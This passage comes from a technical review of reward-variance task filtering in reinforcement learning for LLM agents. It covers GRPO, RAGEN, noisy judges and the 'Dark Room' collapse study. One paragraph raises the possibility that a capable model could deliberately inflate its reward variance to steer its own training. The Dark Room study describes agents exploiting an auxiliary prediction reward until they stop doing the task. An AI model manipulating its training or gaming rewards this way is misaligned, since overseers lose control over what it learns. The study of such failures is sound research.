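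| Successes in eight attempts | Share of problems | Reward variance | Kept at 25% of tasks | Kept at 90% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 0 | None | None |
| 1 or 7 | 19.1% | 0.109 | None | 58% |
| 2 or 6 | 13.6% | 0.188 | 54% | All |
| 3 or 5 | 11.6% | 0.234 | All | All |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0.250 | All | All |

The 90 per cent rule would keep 42 per cent of all problems, not far below the 50.5 per cent with mixed results. The 25 per cent rule would remove every problem that the model had solved exactly once. These make up more than a third of the problems with mixed results, and the model has found a solution to each but rarely uses it. Real batches are smaller and vary more, so the rule would keep some of these problems.

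Yoo and colleagues think such rare successes deserve more weight. Under GRPO, a single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. Their method stores individual rollouts for up to ten steps and reuses those with large advantages alongside new ones. Over three runs with the four-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 27.8 to 29.4 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. The share of problems solved at least once in 8 or 16 attempts rose from 42.0 to 48.9 per cent, a larger gain relative to that variation.

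This suggests that emphasising rare successes can widen the range of problems a model solves. Ranking tasks by variance does nearly the opposite, since it favours tasks with an even split between successes and failures. However, reusing rollouts also gives the model more data per update, and accuracy improved by only 0.13 points in a single run with an eight-billion-parameter model.

Two of their baselines come closer to testing the variance ranking itself. Both drew whole groups from a pool of old and new rollouts, but one drew every group with equal probability and the other favoured groups with a larger spread of rewards. With the four-billion-parameter model, favouring a larger spread gave 26.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 26.9 for equal probability. With the smaller models, the two methods differed by less than 0.2 points. These results give no sign that a larger spread helps once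 the unanimous groups are gone. A strict ranking could behave differently, though, because this preference was slight. The trainer was only 1.23 times as likely to draw an evenly split group as one with a single success.

### Subjects that lose more than others

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* how filtering by reward can change the balance of subjects. Their four-billion-parameter model takes text, images, video and audio. Before reinforcement learning, a fixed version of the model answered each candidate task four times, and they kept the task only if the answers earned at least two different rewards. The last column below shows the mix that would result if each of the four subjects had started with 25 per cent of the tasks.

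| Subject | Removed | Share of the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 74.0% | 17% |
| Video | 69.8% | 20% |
| Several media together | 57.7% | 27% |
| Images with text | 44.2% | 36% |

A filtering rule that ignores subject would more than double the ratio of image tasks to maths tasks. The removal rates do not separate tasks that were too easy from those that were too hard, so the removed maths tasks could be either. Liu and colleagues estimate that filtering saved 2,688 GPU-hours of training (hours of work by one graphics processor). They do not compare the resulting model with one trained on the full set, so the effect of the changed mix on accuracy is unknown.

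Filtering by reward variance could severely skew the mix of tasks for an agent that trains on several environments at once, because larger rewards raise a task's variance and therefore its rank. Suppose a batch contains four ALFWorld chores and four FrozenLake maps, and the agent succeeds half the time on each. Success earns ten times as much in ALFWorld, so the four chores account for 99 per cent of the total variance. A rule that keeps the top-ranked tasks until they cover 90 per cent of the variance would drop every map, even though the agent is equally uncertain about both environments. Ranking tasks separately within each environment would avoid this. The problem did not arise in *RAGEN* and *RAGEN-2* because their agents mostly trained on one environment at a time.

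### More tasks or more attempts

With a fixed number of rollouts, a trainer can attempt many tasks a few times each or a few tasks many times each. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained agents on ordinary Sokoban, varying this split, and tested them on Sokoban, Sokoban drawn with unfamiliar symbols, and FrozenLake. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its task counts assume the paper's usual total of 128 rollouts.

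| Attempts per task | Tasks | Sokoban | Unfamiliar symbols | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 21.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| 16 | 8 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 32 | 20.7 | 25.4 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 64 | 19.9 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 128 | 19.5 | 22.3 | 12.5 |

Four attempts per task gave the best results on both unfamiliar games. Wang and colleagues conclude that a variety of tasks helps an agent generalise, provided that it can still compare several attempts at the same task. The evidence for needing several attempts is stronger than the evidence for variety. With 256 test puzzles, differences of up to about seven percentage points could be chance, and the advantage of 32 tasks over eight is within that margin on both games. The fall on FrozenLake from 21.5 to 12.5 per cent exceeds it.

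Four attempts also did best among the unfiltered runs in the similar sweep in *RAGEN-2*, which used a larger model. The benefit there appeared on Sokoban itself, where going from eight tasks per batch to 32 raised success by 8.6 points, compared with only 0.4 in *RAGEN*. Both studies suggest that eight tasks per batch may be too few, but they are weak evidence that four attempts is best in general.

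Dividing a batch into more tasks with fewer attempts each can also leave a filter with more distinct tasks but fewer rollouts. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt at any task. If the batch has eight tasks with 16 attempts each, an average of 7.8 tasks have mixed results, and they supply 124 rollouts. If it has 32 tasks with four attempts each, all four attempts get the same result on about two-fifths of the tasks. The filter removes those, which leaves an average of 18.8 tasks and 75 rollouts.

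Fewer attempts also make the ranking cruder. With four pass-or-fail attempts, a mixed group can have only two variances, a lower one for one or three successes and a higher one for two. Much of the ranking then depends on ties and luck.

### Screening tasks before training

*RAGEN* filters tasks again at every training step, so a task dropped at one step can return at a later one. If an agent forgets how to solve an easy puzzle, its attempts begin to fail, their rewards vary again, and the puzzle re-enters training. Liu and colleagues screened the dataset only once, before training, so the tasks they dropped could not return. Screening this way also removes many tasks that the model could have learned. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, all four of its screening attempts fail in 66 per cent of cases, and the problem is permanently removed.

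Deng, Hou and colleagues (not the Deng and colleagues who studied collapse in search agents) reduced this risk in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) by screening the training questions more than once. Their SR²AM agents use tools to answer questions in maths, science, data analysis and web research. For the eight-billion-parameter agent, they filtered the questions outside web research, keeping those the model solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts.

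The 30-billion-parameter version started from a stronger model, so they kept only questions that model solved in one to six of eight attempts. This range removes easy questions more strictly than hard ones. After 160 of the 200 training steps, they screened further questions with the partly trained model and used them for the remaining 40 steps.

Deng and colleagues filtered web questions differently because full attempts with searches cost too much. They had a separate large model answer each question 32 times from memory and kept those it got right less than 30 per cent of the time. The questions kept probably require a search, but this test doesn't measure whether the agent's own results on them vary, so the agent might still answer some correctly every time and others never.

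Deng and colleagues also set the balance of subjects by hand. For the smaller agent, 124,596 web questions and 110,086 questions from other subjects passed the screening. They worried that so much web data would bias training, so they kept only a third of the web questions, which lowered their share from 53 to about 27 per cent. In the larger agent's final set of 20,701 questions, 37 per cent came from web research.

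These projects show how trainers use filtering in practice, but neither compares otherwise identical models trained with and without it. SR²AM's larger agent averaged 71.3 per cent over 11 tests, close to some much bigger models, but filtering is only one of many possible reasons for that score.

Deng and colleagues tried *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling and found that it performed no better than ordinary GRPO, though they give no figures. They had already screened most of the data for mixed results, so dynamic sampling probably had fewer unanimous groups to replace than it would have had without screening. The result suggests that a second filter adds little, but it is weak evidence against filtering unscreened data.

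### The price of a mixed group

Finding a task with mixed results takes attempts, and the number needed depends on the agent's success rate *p*. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*, after which the agent needs an average of 1/(1 − *p*) more attempts to produce a failure. If the first attempt fails, it needs an average of 1/*p* more to produce a success. The expected total is

$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

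One success and one failure are enough to show that a task is neither always solved nor never solved. Getting both takes three attempts on average if the agent solves the task half the time, about ten if its success rate is 10 or 90 per cent, and 100 if it is 1 or 99 per cent. A trainer with a limited budget will therefore find mostly tasks of middling difficulty, even without ranking them by variance. Deng and colleagues save some attempts by stopping the screening of a question as soon as the result is certain.

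Filtering during training either shrinks the batch or requires generating more answers to refill it. Yoo and colleagues let the batch shrink, so the smallest model learned from an average of 692 new answers per step instead of 2,048. Dynamic sampling would refill the batch, but because only about a third of that model's answers survived the filter, it would have to generate about 6,060 per step to keep 2,048. *SR²AM* gives this extra generation as the reason for screening tasks in advance.

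Filtering also saves less time when generating answers takes up most of each step. In *RAGEN-2*'s Sokoban runs, where updates evidently took much of the time, the filter shortened steps considerably. Yoo and colleagues' ordinary GRPO runs with the four-billion-parameter model already left out unanimous groups, and the update took 40 of the 194 seconds per step. Even a filter that removed every remaining group could have saved only about a fifth of the time.

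### Learning from unanimous groups

A trainer can also try to use the groups that a filter would discard. The simplest way is to score more than the final answer, so that fewer groups have identical rewards. The reward for SR²AM prioritizes a correct answer but also depends on the response's structure and whether the final answer can be extracted. The agent can therefore still learn to produce well-formed output from a group of eight wrong answers.

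In the second phase of their reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues also rewarded the model for correctly identifying physical properties and materials. Even if every final answer is wrong, a response that identified the material can still earn more than one that did not. From the end of the first phase, the score rose by 13.1 points on PhysBench, a test of physical understanding, and by 21.1 points on OmniBench, which combines several media. The second phase also used different tasks and extended the training, so the richer reward may account for only part of these gains.

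Richer rewards carry a risk under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and so can turn a small difference in format into a full-sized update. Rewarding correct intermediate steps lets such an update reinforce more useful behavior, if the checker can judge those steps reliably.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) leaves them unchanged and uses entropy to construct the advantages. In principle, this lets the model learn from tasks it always solves or always fails. The effect on variety would depend on which tokens get the largest advantages. If every answer in the group is correct, extra weight on the model's most likely tokens would narrow the policy further, while extra weight on unlikely ones would help preserve alternative solutions. If every answer is wrong, negative advantages discourage the answers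 the model tried but do not indicate which untried answer would be better.

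## Conditions under which filtering fails to prevent collapse

A reward-variance filter can help only if rewards differ because the agent behaved differently, some tasks show such differences more than others, and the filter removes the cause of the collapse. Researchers have tested a filter in a few of the conditions where these requirements are not met. In the others, they have shown only that training goes wrong, so the claim that a filter would fail there is a prediction.

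### Random environments

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues trained FrozenLake agents with and without the filter at levels of ice randomness from 0 to 100 per cent. Success fell in both groups as randomness increased. The filtered agents kept a clear lead up to 50 per cent randomness but lost it at 80 to 100 per cent. The experiment measured success but not when collapse occurred.

Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that random slips make rewards vary whatever the agent does, so high variance no longer identifies useful tasks. The result at 100 per cent randomness may not need this explanation, because if the agent's choices had no effect there, every policy would succeed equally often and no training method could show an advantage. The result at 80 per cent is more informative. Wang and colleagues also write that mutual information fell steadily as randomness rose, but the figure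 they cite plots success rates.

In the earlier paper *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues found that filtering delayed collapse under PPO even though the ice diverted two moves out of three. If both papers count randomness in the same way, filtering stops helping somewhere between 67 and 80 per cent randomness. This estimate is uncertain, because fewer updates could also explain the delay in *RAGEN*.

The risky arm in Bandit is the extreme case. It pays out one time in four, so an agent that always pulls it has a reward variance of 0.1875, however it words its reasoning. The chance that all 16 pulls in a group fail is only 1 per cent, so a rule that drops unanimous groups would almost always keep this task. A rule that ranks tasks by variance would also favour it. A pass-or-fail puzzle that involves no luck has a higher variance only if the agent solves it between 25 and 75 per cent of the time.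 A puzzle solved one time in five has a variance of 0.16 and ranks lower, even though the agent still has much to learn from it.

Variance from luck also does not shrink as the agent improves. Suppose a batch contains two tasks like the risky arm and six puzzles that involve no luck, and the agent solves each puzzle half the time. The two luck tasks hold 20 per cent of the batch's total variance. Once the agent solves the puzzles 95 per cent of the time, the luck tasks hold 57 per cent. The filter would increasingly select tasks from which the agent can learn nothing. This is only a prediction, because the FrozenLake sweep made all maps more random at once.

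An appendix to *RAGEN-2* estimates the damage under GRPO. If luck contributes σ²(*x*) to a task's total reward variance *V*(*x*), the expected squared error of the gradient from *G* rollouts is at least

$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{V(x)}\;\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$$

where *s* is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability. Wang and colleagues conclude that low reward variance makes the error larger. But the total variance includes the luck, so the fraction is luck's share of the variance and cannot exceed one. For a given average size of *s*, the bound is highest when all the variance is luck, however large that variance is. The risky arm has the highest possible value, yet a ranking by variance places it near the top.

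Random grading errors can make results vary on a task that the agent always passes or always fails. Language models often score work that a simple program cannot check. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), for example, used open-weight models as judges in developing a model for legal, tax and news work. Suppose such a judge misjudges 5 per cent of answers at random, and the agent always fails a certain task. In 56 per cent of groups of 16 attempts, at least one wrong answer passes, so the group appears to have mixed results. If exactly one passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and reinforces the wrong answer.

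A trainer could correct for this by grading every answer twice. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance that the judge adds, and the filter can subtract this estimate from the observed variance before ranking tasks. In the example, the observed variance and the estimate both average 0.0475, so the difference is zero and the filter drops the task. The correction doesn't remove variance caused by randomness in the environment, because both scores are for the same episode. It also doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes both times.

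### Tasks with similar variance

Ranking tasks by variance helps little when their variances are nearly the same. Wang and colleagues suggest a check that needs only one batch of rollouts. The trainer measures the reward spread of each task, then divides the standard deviation of these spreads by their mean. A high ratio means that the spread differs widely between tasks. *RAGEN-2* reports the ratio for three settings.

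| Setting | Tasks × rollouts | Mean spread | Lowest and highest | Ratio | Change in success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 14 billion parameters | 8 × 8 | 2.24 | 0.10 and 6.00 | 1.29 | +4.6 points |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 32 × 4 | 2.49 | 0.05 and 6.52 | 1.16 | +3.2 points |
| FrozenLake, 3 billion, GRPO | 32 × 8 | 0.54 | 0.22 and 0.76 | 0.33 | −5.0 points |

Filtering helped in both Sokoban settings and hurt in FrozenLake, as the ratio would suggest. But three settings from two games are too few to establish a predictor, since any other difference between the games, such as the size of the rewards, would fit these results equally well. FrozenLake with PPO would be a better test because filtering added 10.9 points there. A low ratio in that setting would have wrongly suggested that filtering would hurt, but the paper does not report the ratio for it.

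In the paper's main results, the filter lowered GRPO's success on FrozenLake by 3.0 points. This loss is within the margin of error for those runs, so it may be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues explain that when all tasks have similar variance, the filter in effect discards tasks at random. But at the usual keep rate of 0.9, the dropped tasks can account for at most 10 per cent of the total spread. In the FrozenLake batch, the total is about 17.3 and every task has a spread of at least 0.22, so the filter could drop at most seven of the 32 tasks. Dropping so few tasks seems unlikely to cause a five-point loss.

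The FrozenLake figures are odd. The reported mean is 0.54, but with rewards of 0 and 1, a group of eight cannot have a variance above 0.29 or a standard deviation above 0.53. Penalties for malformed output would widen the range, but such output would have to be very common to explain the gap. The Sokoban figures make sense as standard deviations.

The ratio also ignores the overall level of variance. It is near zero for a batch of 32 tasks that the agent solves half the time, which is ideal for learning, and for a batch of 32 tasks with the same tiny variance, which is nearly useless. If 30 tasks have no variance and the other two have equally small amounts, the ratio is 3.9. From that value, one would expect filtering to work very well, but it would leave the agent only two tasks to learn from. A trainer who uses the ratio should also check the mean variance.

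When rewards are pass-or-fail and an agent is moderately good at every task, the tasks often have similar reward variances. Success rates from 30 to 70 per cent all give variances between 0.21 and 0.25. The filter then has little to remove, and *RAGEN* explains the small gain on WebShop this way. Filtering such a batch wastes some rollouts but should seldom do serious harm.

### Variance from the wrong source

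Rewards can also vary because of something the agent controls that does not help with the task. Yu Wang, an independent researcher who was not part of the *RAGEN* team, studied an extreme case in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026). The title refers to the puzzle of why an agent that tries to avoid surprise would not simply stay in a dark, empty room, where nothing unexpected happens.

The agents received a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. At each step, the agent predicted its location, whether it would see any objects, and the state of containers such as cupboards. A program scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the agent received a reward of 0.1 times the change in score since the previous step. These changes mostly cancel over an episode, so the total prediction reward could never exceed 0.1, while completing a chore in ALFWorld earned a reward of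 10.

Wang did 74 training runs, most of them 150 steps long, with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each step used eight tasks with four rollouts each. Before a run finished, Wang published a code that prevented anyone from later changing the wording of the prediction about its result.

The extra reward looks harmless because it is at most 1 per cent of the reward for success. GRPO removes that protection when all the attempts at a task fail. Suppose every failed rollout earns the same task reward *C*, and rollout *i* also earns λ*s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is its prediction score and λ sets the size of the extra reward:

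$$R_i = C + \lambda s_i$$

The group's mean reward is then *C* + λ*s̄*, where *s̄* is the average prediction score. The standard deviation is λσₛ, where σₛ is the standard deviation of the scores. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

λ cancels, so reducing the extra reward does not weaken its effect. For example, if four failed rollouts have scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. In a group with one real success and three equal failures, the success has an advantage of 1.73. Predicting well during a failure is therefore reinforced almost as strongly as completing the task.

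The agents also lost 0.1 for each invalid action, so λ cancels only if the prediction rewards vary much more than these penalties. The software adds a millionth to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which affects the result only when the rewards are almost identical.

Wang tested the cancellation by setting λ to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in groups where every attempt failed were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, so a tenfold change in the reward made no clear difference. All three agents ended with success rates of 0 or 1 per cent. (The advantages are larger than in the worked example because the trainer calculated the mean and standard deviation over every step of the four rollouts, up to 200 values.)

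All eleven runs that kept this reward with GRPO's usual division collapsed, nine in ALFWorld and two in WebShop. These runs covered all three model sizes, groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts, and both GRPO and GiGPO. With the four-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, success rose to 34.4 per cent at step 25 and fell to zero by step 85.

The agents had settled into behaviour whose results were easy to predict. By the end, the predictions in ALFWorld were nearly always right, but the episodes ran to the 50-step limit and the agents completed almost nothing. A collapsed agent with 1.7 billion parameters visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93 per cent of the time. Only 0.5 per cent of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3 per cent for the healthy agent, so it would have looked like the better agent in checks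 of output format.

The process reinforces itself because an agent that stays in predictable places fails more often, which produces more groups whose rollouts differ mainly in prediction. In the two runs with data on the share of groups with no successes, that share reached 100 per cent when the success rate reached zero.

Wang then removed parts of the setup one at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for the four-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. The training figure averages the last six checks of 32 episodes each, and the final test used 140 games.

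| Setup | End of training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| Prediction reward | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| No prediction reward, without the division | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| Prediction reward, skipping groups in which every attempt fails | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| Random reward with the same variance | 23.4 | – |

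Removing the division by the group's standard deviation prevented the collapse. Even then, an agent trained without the prediction reward did about as well as one trained with it. Training with the prediction reward also did not collapse under PPO and two other algorithms, none of which use this division. These comparisons make the division by far the most likely cause, although most setups were run only once and all used one family of models.

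Skipping groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, and removed between 23 and 77 per cent of the training samples at each step. Wang calls this a partial rescue because success at the end of training was about ten points lower than with ordinary GRPO. On the larger final test, the gap was 2.2 points, well within the margin of error, so the rescue may have been nearly complete.

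This form of filtering therefore worked, but a reward-variance filter would do the same only while some groups have mixed results. In ALFWorld, one success in four attempts gives a reward variance of about 19, whereas the prediction reward alone can contribute at most 0.01. A filter that keeps 90 per cent of the total variance would therefore usually drop the failed groups. If all eight groups fail, however, the same filter ranks them by small reward differences, such as those from prediction accuracy, and keeps the groups with the largest differences for training.

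Batches in which every group fails become common as an agent gets worse. Wang estimates that the share of groups with no successes rose from about 65 per cent to over 90 per cent in the original run. If groups fail independently, all eight groups fail in 3 per cent of batches when the share is 65 per cent, and in 43 per cent of batches when it is 90 per cent. A filter that always keeps half the tasks would have trouble sooner. At 65 per cent, an average of only 2.8 of the eight groups have any success, so the filter would usually have to include at least one failed group to keep four. Nobody tested either filter in these runs, so these failures are predictions.

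WebShop tasks are also hard to filter because a purchase can earn partial credit, so groups rarely fail outright and there are almost none to skip. In the smaller version of WebShop, the prediction reward reduced success from 60.4 to 1.0 per cent, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4 per cent.

The random reward in the last row of the table is also relevant to noisy environments. It varied as much as the prediction reward, but the agent could not influence it. Success fell by 26 points but did not get stuck at zero. Random variance can therefore seriously reduce success under GRPO, but in this comparison success collapsed completely only when the agent could learn to earn the irrelevant reward.

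*RAGEN-2* lists as a limitation the related risk that a capable model could deliberately increase its reward variance to influence the filter. Ordinary training gives the model no direct incentive to do this, because the filter selects tasks but does not reward the model for variance. The model would have to understand how its training works and have a goal of influencing it. Wang and colleagues do not report an example.

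### Reward errors shared across tasks

Some graders make the same mistake every time, so grading twice does not reveal it. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied what happens when many tasks share such a mistake. They trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems. In every run, the checker accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer for each problem. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others several or all problems shared one.

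Before reinforcement learning, about 13 per cent of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5 per cent, and true accuracy reached 97 per cent. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose to an average of 16 per cent, and true accuracy was 84 per cent.

The difference arises because all the problems train the same parameters. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on the others, and when the checker rejects it, less likely. Training on the other 63 problems therefore counteracts an error that the checker makes on only one, but not an error it makes on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the effect of sharing the wrong answer almost disappeared.

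A more widely shared error led to more wrong answers at every learning rate where training converged, but the size of this effect is less certain. When all problems shared the error, the final share of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 56 per cent over ten runs, and in five of them it was below the starting level. With a learning rate three times higher, the share rose in all ten runs.

Li and colleagues did not test a filter, so its effect can only be calculated. A reward-variance filter counts an accepted wrong answer as a success. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and the shared wrong answer 20 per cent. If the checker accepts the wrong answer, the model's pass rate is 50 per cent and the variance is 0.25. If the checker rejects it, the pass rate is 30 per cent and the variance is 0.21. The filter would therefore favour problems that reinforce the error and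 drop those that correct it.

The filter's preference reverses when the model is more accurate. If the model answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, the variance is 0.16 on problems where the checker accepts the error and 0.24 where it rejects it, so the filter would favour the problems that correct the mistake. Filtering could therefore make a shared error worse early in training and help to remove it later. Fixing the checker is more reliable, but the result depends on which errors are fixed. In the same study, two corrections that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

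### When few mixed tasks remain

A filter needs tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. These can run out because the agent has mastered all the tasks or because it has stopped succeeding. Reward variance is low in both cases, so a trainer has to check the mean reward to tell which has happened.

The claim that filtering fails when mixed tasks run out is still a prediction. In *RAGEN-2*'s Sokoban runs, fewer tasks passed the filter as training went on, but Wang and colleagues do not link any collapse to this. Such a collapse would have been hard to observe, because their early-stopping rule for low reward variance ended runs just when the mixed tasks would be running out.

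Mixed tasks can run out quickly when an agent gets worse. With eight tasks and 16 rollouts per task, an agent that succeeds 1 per cent of the time produces no successes in 28 per cent of batches. If its success rate falls to 0.1 per cent, that share rises to 88 per cent.

If the filter requires a minimum reward variance and no task reaches it, the trainer skips the update, which avoids harm but leaves the agent unchanged. A filter that compares tasks only with one another still selects some of them if small penalties make their rewards differ. Under GRPO, these penalties then have a full-size effect on the update, as the prediction reward did in the Dark Room study, and the agent mainly learns to avoid invalid actions. Collapse does not necessarily follow, since Wang's ordinary GRPO runs had the same penalty and did not collapse.

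Once an agent has stopped succeeding, removing the original cause may not restore its performance. Seventy steps after an agent first scored zero, Wang removed GRPO's division and continued training. The large advantages disappeared, but the success rate was still zero in all 11 checks over the next 50 steps. Gradually reducing the prediction reward to zero also failed when most of the reduction came after performance had begun to fall. When the reward was gone before that point, the agent finished at 40.1 per cent. A filter introduced after an agent has stopped succeeding would face the same problem, because it can only choose among rollouts the agent still produces. The trainer would have to add easier tasks or return to an earlier version of the model.

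### Causes that do not depend on the choice of tasks

Some possible causes of collapse affect every task. One is a numerical mismatch between the program that generates rollouts and the program that computes updates. Both run the same model, but they may round numbers differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The trainer then updates the model as if the text had come from a slightly different policy.

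Small differences between the two programs' token probabilities can add up over a long episode. If each token's log-probability is off by about 0.01 at random, the total over 2,000 tokens is typically off by 0.45, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole rollout differ by a factor of about 1.6.

*RAGEN-2* does not test this mismatch but cites two papers on it. Judging by their titles, Qi and colleagues (2025) recommend the 16-bit number format FP16, and Yaxiang Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend changing the learning rate during training. Under GRPO, a filter should offer little protection, because any error in the reward-driven update must come from groups with differing rewards, which the filter keeps.

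The Dark Room study provides limited evidence about how much the mismatch matters. It used separate systems for generating rollouts and for training, both with 16-bit calculations, and the agents without the prediction reward did not collapse in 150 steps. Any mismatch was therefore not enough to cause a collapse in those runs, but it could still matter in longer training or with different software.

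Old rollouts may also cause collapse that filtering does not prevent. When a trainer uses one batch for several updates, the policy changes after each one, so later updates train it on text that an earlier version wrote. *RAGEN* reports that reusing batches slowed learning and hurt generalisation, but not that it caused collapse. The test also did not compare filtered and unfiltered runs, so it is only a prediction that filtering would fail against old data.

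A filter may reduce the problem of stale data. *RAGEN* usually makes four updates per batch, so the policy has changed three times before the last one. If each update still used the same number of rollouts, a filter that kept half the batch would leave two updates, and the policy would change only once before the last. Fresher data could therefore explain part of the delay in collapse that *RAGEN* attributes to selecting uncertain tasks. That part is probably small, because no collapse was reported when a batch was used for five or ten updates.

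Another experiment by Wang gives the clearest evidence of a cause outside the rewards. Wang trained the model directly to write the correct description of the next observation, alongside ordinary GRPO, instead of rewarding correct predictions. This extra training bypassed both the reward and GRPO's division. Two of three runs with the eight-billion-parameter model still collapsed to zero success, one of them after reaching 71.9 per cent. The third finished with 85.0 per cent on the final test.

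The strength and content of the extra training both seemed to matter. One run that had collapsed at full strength reached 65.1 per cent by the end of training when the strength was halved. A run that learned descriptions taken from the wrong situations also did not collapse, and it scored 79.3 per cent on the final test. With so few runs, some of these differences could be due to chance.

Wang observed collapse under this training but did not combine the training with a task filter, and so did not show that a filter would fail to prevent it. In one of the collapsed runs, every attempt in every group eventually failed. At that point, a filter would have had no successes to select, and the extra training would have continued unchanged unless the filter also removed the failed groups from it.

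## Filtering compared with methods that act on diversity directly

A reward-variance filter selects which tasks an agent learns from. It compares the scores of the agent's attempts but not what the agent did in them, so any effect on the variety of its behaviour is indirect. Other methods keep every task. Some adjust the KL penalty, the clipping range or the entropy bonus to change how far an update can move the policy. Others reward rollouts that differ from one another or penalise the agent for repeating itself.

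Any of these methods might preserve several ways of succeeding, or it might only make the output more random. A method may also help more or less once a filter has removed some of the tasks.

### Loosening the limits on each update

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues separately tested two changes to PPO, both modelled on *DAPO*. The first removed the KL penalty from the objective, leaving the reward-driven part and the entropy bonus. The second raised the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and kept the lower one at 0.2. Each change raised peak success and delayed collapse. The paper presents the results only as training curves and gives no figures for the length of the delay.

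The wider clipping range lets rare outputs gain probability modestly faster. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 and every batch raises it by the maximum that clipping allows. With an upper limit of 0.2, the token takes 13 batches to reach a probability of 0.1, and with 0.28 it takes ten. The higher limit applies to any token with a positive advantage, including those in a rollout that succeeded by luck. It therefore helps unusual outputs whether or not they belong to a different way of solving the task.

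The KL result is more surprising, because the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, whose output is usually more varied, and so should slow the narrowing. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the penalty restricts exploration. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's text adventure, however, a larger KL weight improved success. The two studies used different games and models, so the best weight probably depends on the task.

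Neither test in *RAGEN* counted distinct actions or solutions, so the tests are evidence of steadier training and higher success, but not of more varied behaviour.

Filtered training has included both changes from the start, since StarPO-S combines them with the filter. *RAGEN-2* is more informative about clipping, because Wang and colleagues used the wider clipping range in their PPO runs both with and without the filter. The unfiltered Sokoban agents still did poorly, so the wider range was not enough on its own, and adding the filter improved the results. It is unknown how much the filter would help with the narrower range.

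### KL and entropy strength against the keep rate

*RAGEN-2* also compares the filter with the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Wang and colleagues varied the strength of each term and the filter's keep rate, then compared each run's success, mutual information and conditional entropy at step 10 with those at step 400.

The paper reports in its main text that changing the KL penalty or the entropy bonus shifted conditional entropy much more than mutual information, and rarely produced an agent with both high mutual information and clearly better success. Too much entropy made training unstable and performance collapsed, while a stronger KL penalty mainly kept the policy near its reference model. Stronger filtering, by contrast, raised both mutual information and success.

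The main text's claim that only the filter has a clear effect on mutual information seems to conflict with the curves in Appendix D.1, where mutual information stayed stable with any one of the three methods.

Both descriptions could be true if they use different points of comparison. For example, retrieval accuracy might start at 60 per cent in every run, then fall to 30 without any intervention, stay at 60 with a stronger KL penalty and rise to 85 with the filter. The KL penalty would then have left mutual information where it started, but prevented it from falling. This reading also fits the paper's theorem on the KL constraint.

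This reading resolves only part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues also write in the main text that entropy-based stabilisers cannot prevent template collapse, while the appendix curves suggest that one did. The comparison also probably doesn't isolate the effect of an entropy bonus, because the paper's standard settings already include one of 0.001. The "no filtering" run therefore probably had the bonus too, and the entropy run presumably used a different strength.

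The appendix's six measures also don't provide six independent confirmations. One is conditional entropy, which measures randomness rather than input dependence. Another checks whether the true input is among the eight best matches, which is always the case if the batch holds only eight inputs, so this measure can fall only in runs with more inputs per batch.

The appendix curves fit poorly with the paper's theory that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus erase input dependence. The sweeps also cast doubt on it, because changing the weights of these two terms barely changed mutual information, even though Wang and colleagues list tuning them as the remedy. The filter probably helped in these runs for another reason, such as removing noisy updates.

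Wang and colleagues call the filter complementary to KL and entropy tuning. Their filtered runs included a small entropy bonus, so the combination works at that one setting. But their sweeps compare the three methods as alternatives. A grid that varied the keep rate and the KL weight together would show whether a strong KL penalty makes the filter unnecessary, or whether the filter allows a weaker penalty.

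Other methods, such as Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, control entropy token by token. In the single-turn maths experiments by Yu and colleagues, they retained barely more strategies than ordinary GRPO. Each method was run once, and the differences are too small to show a clear benefit.

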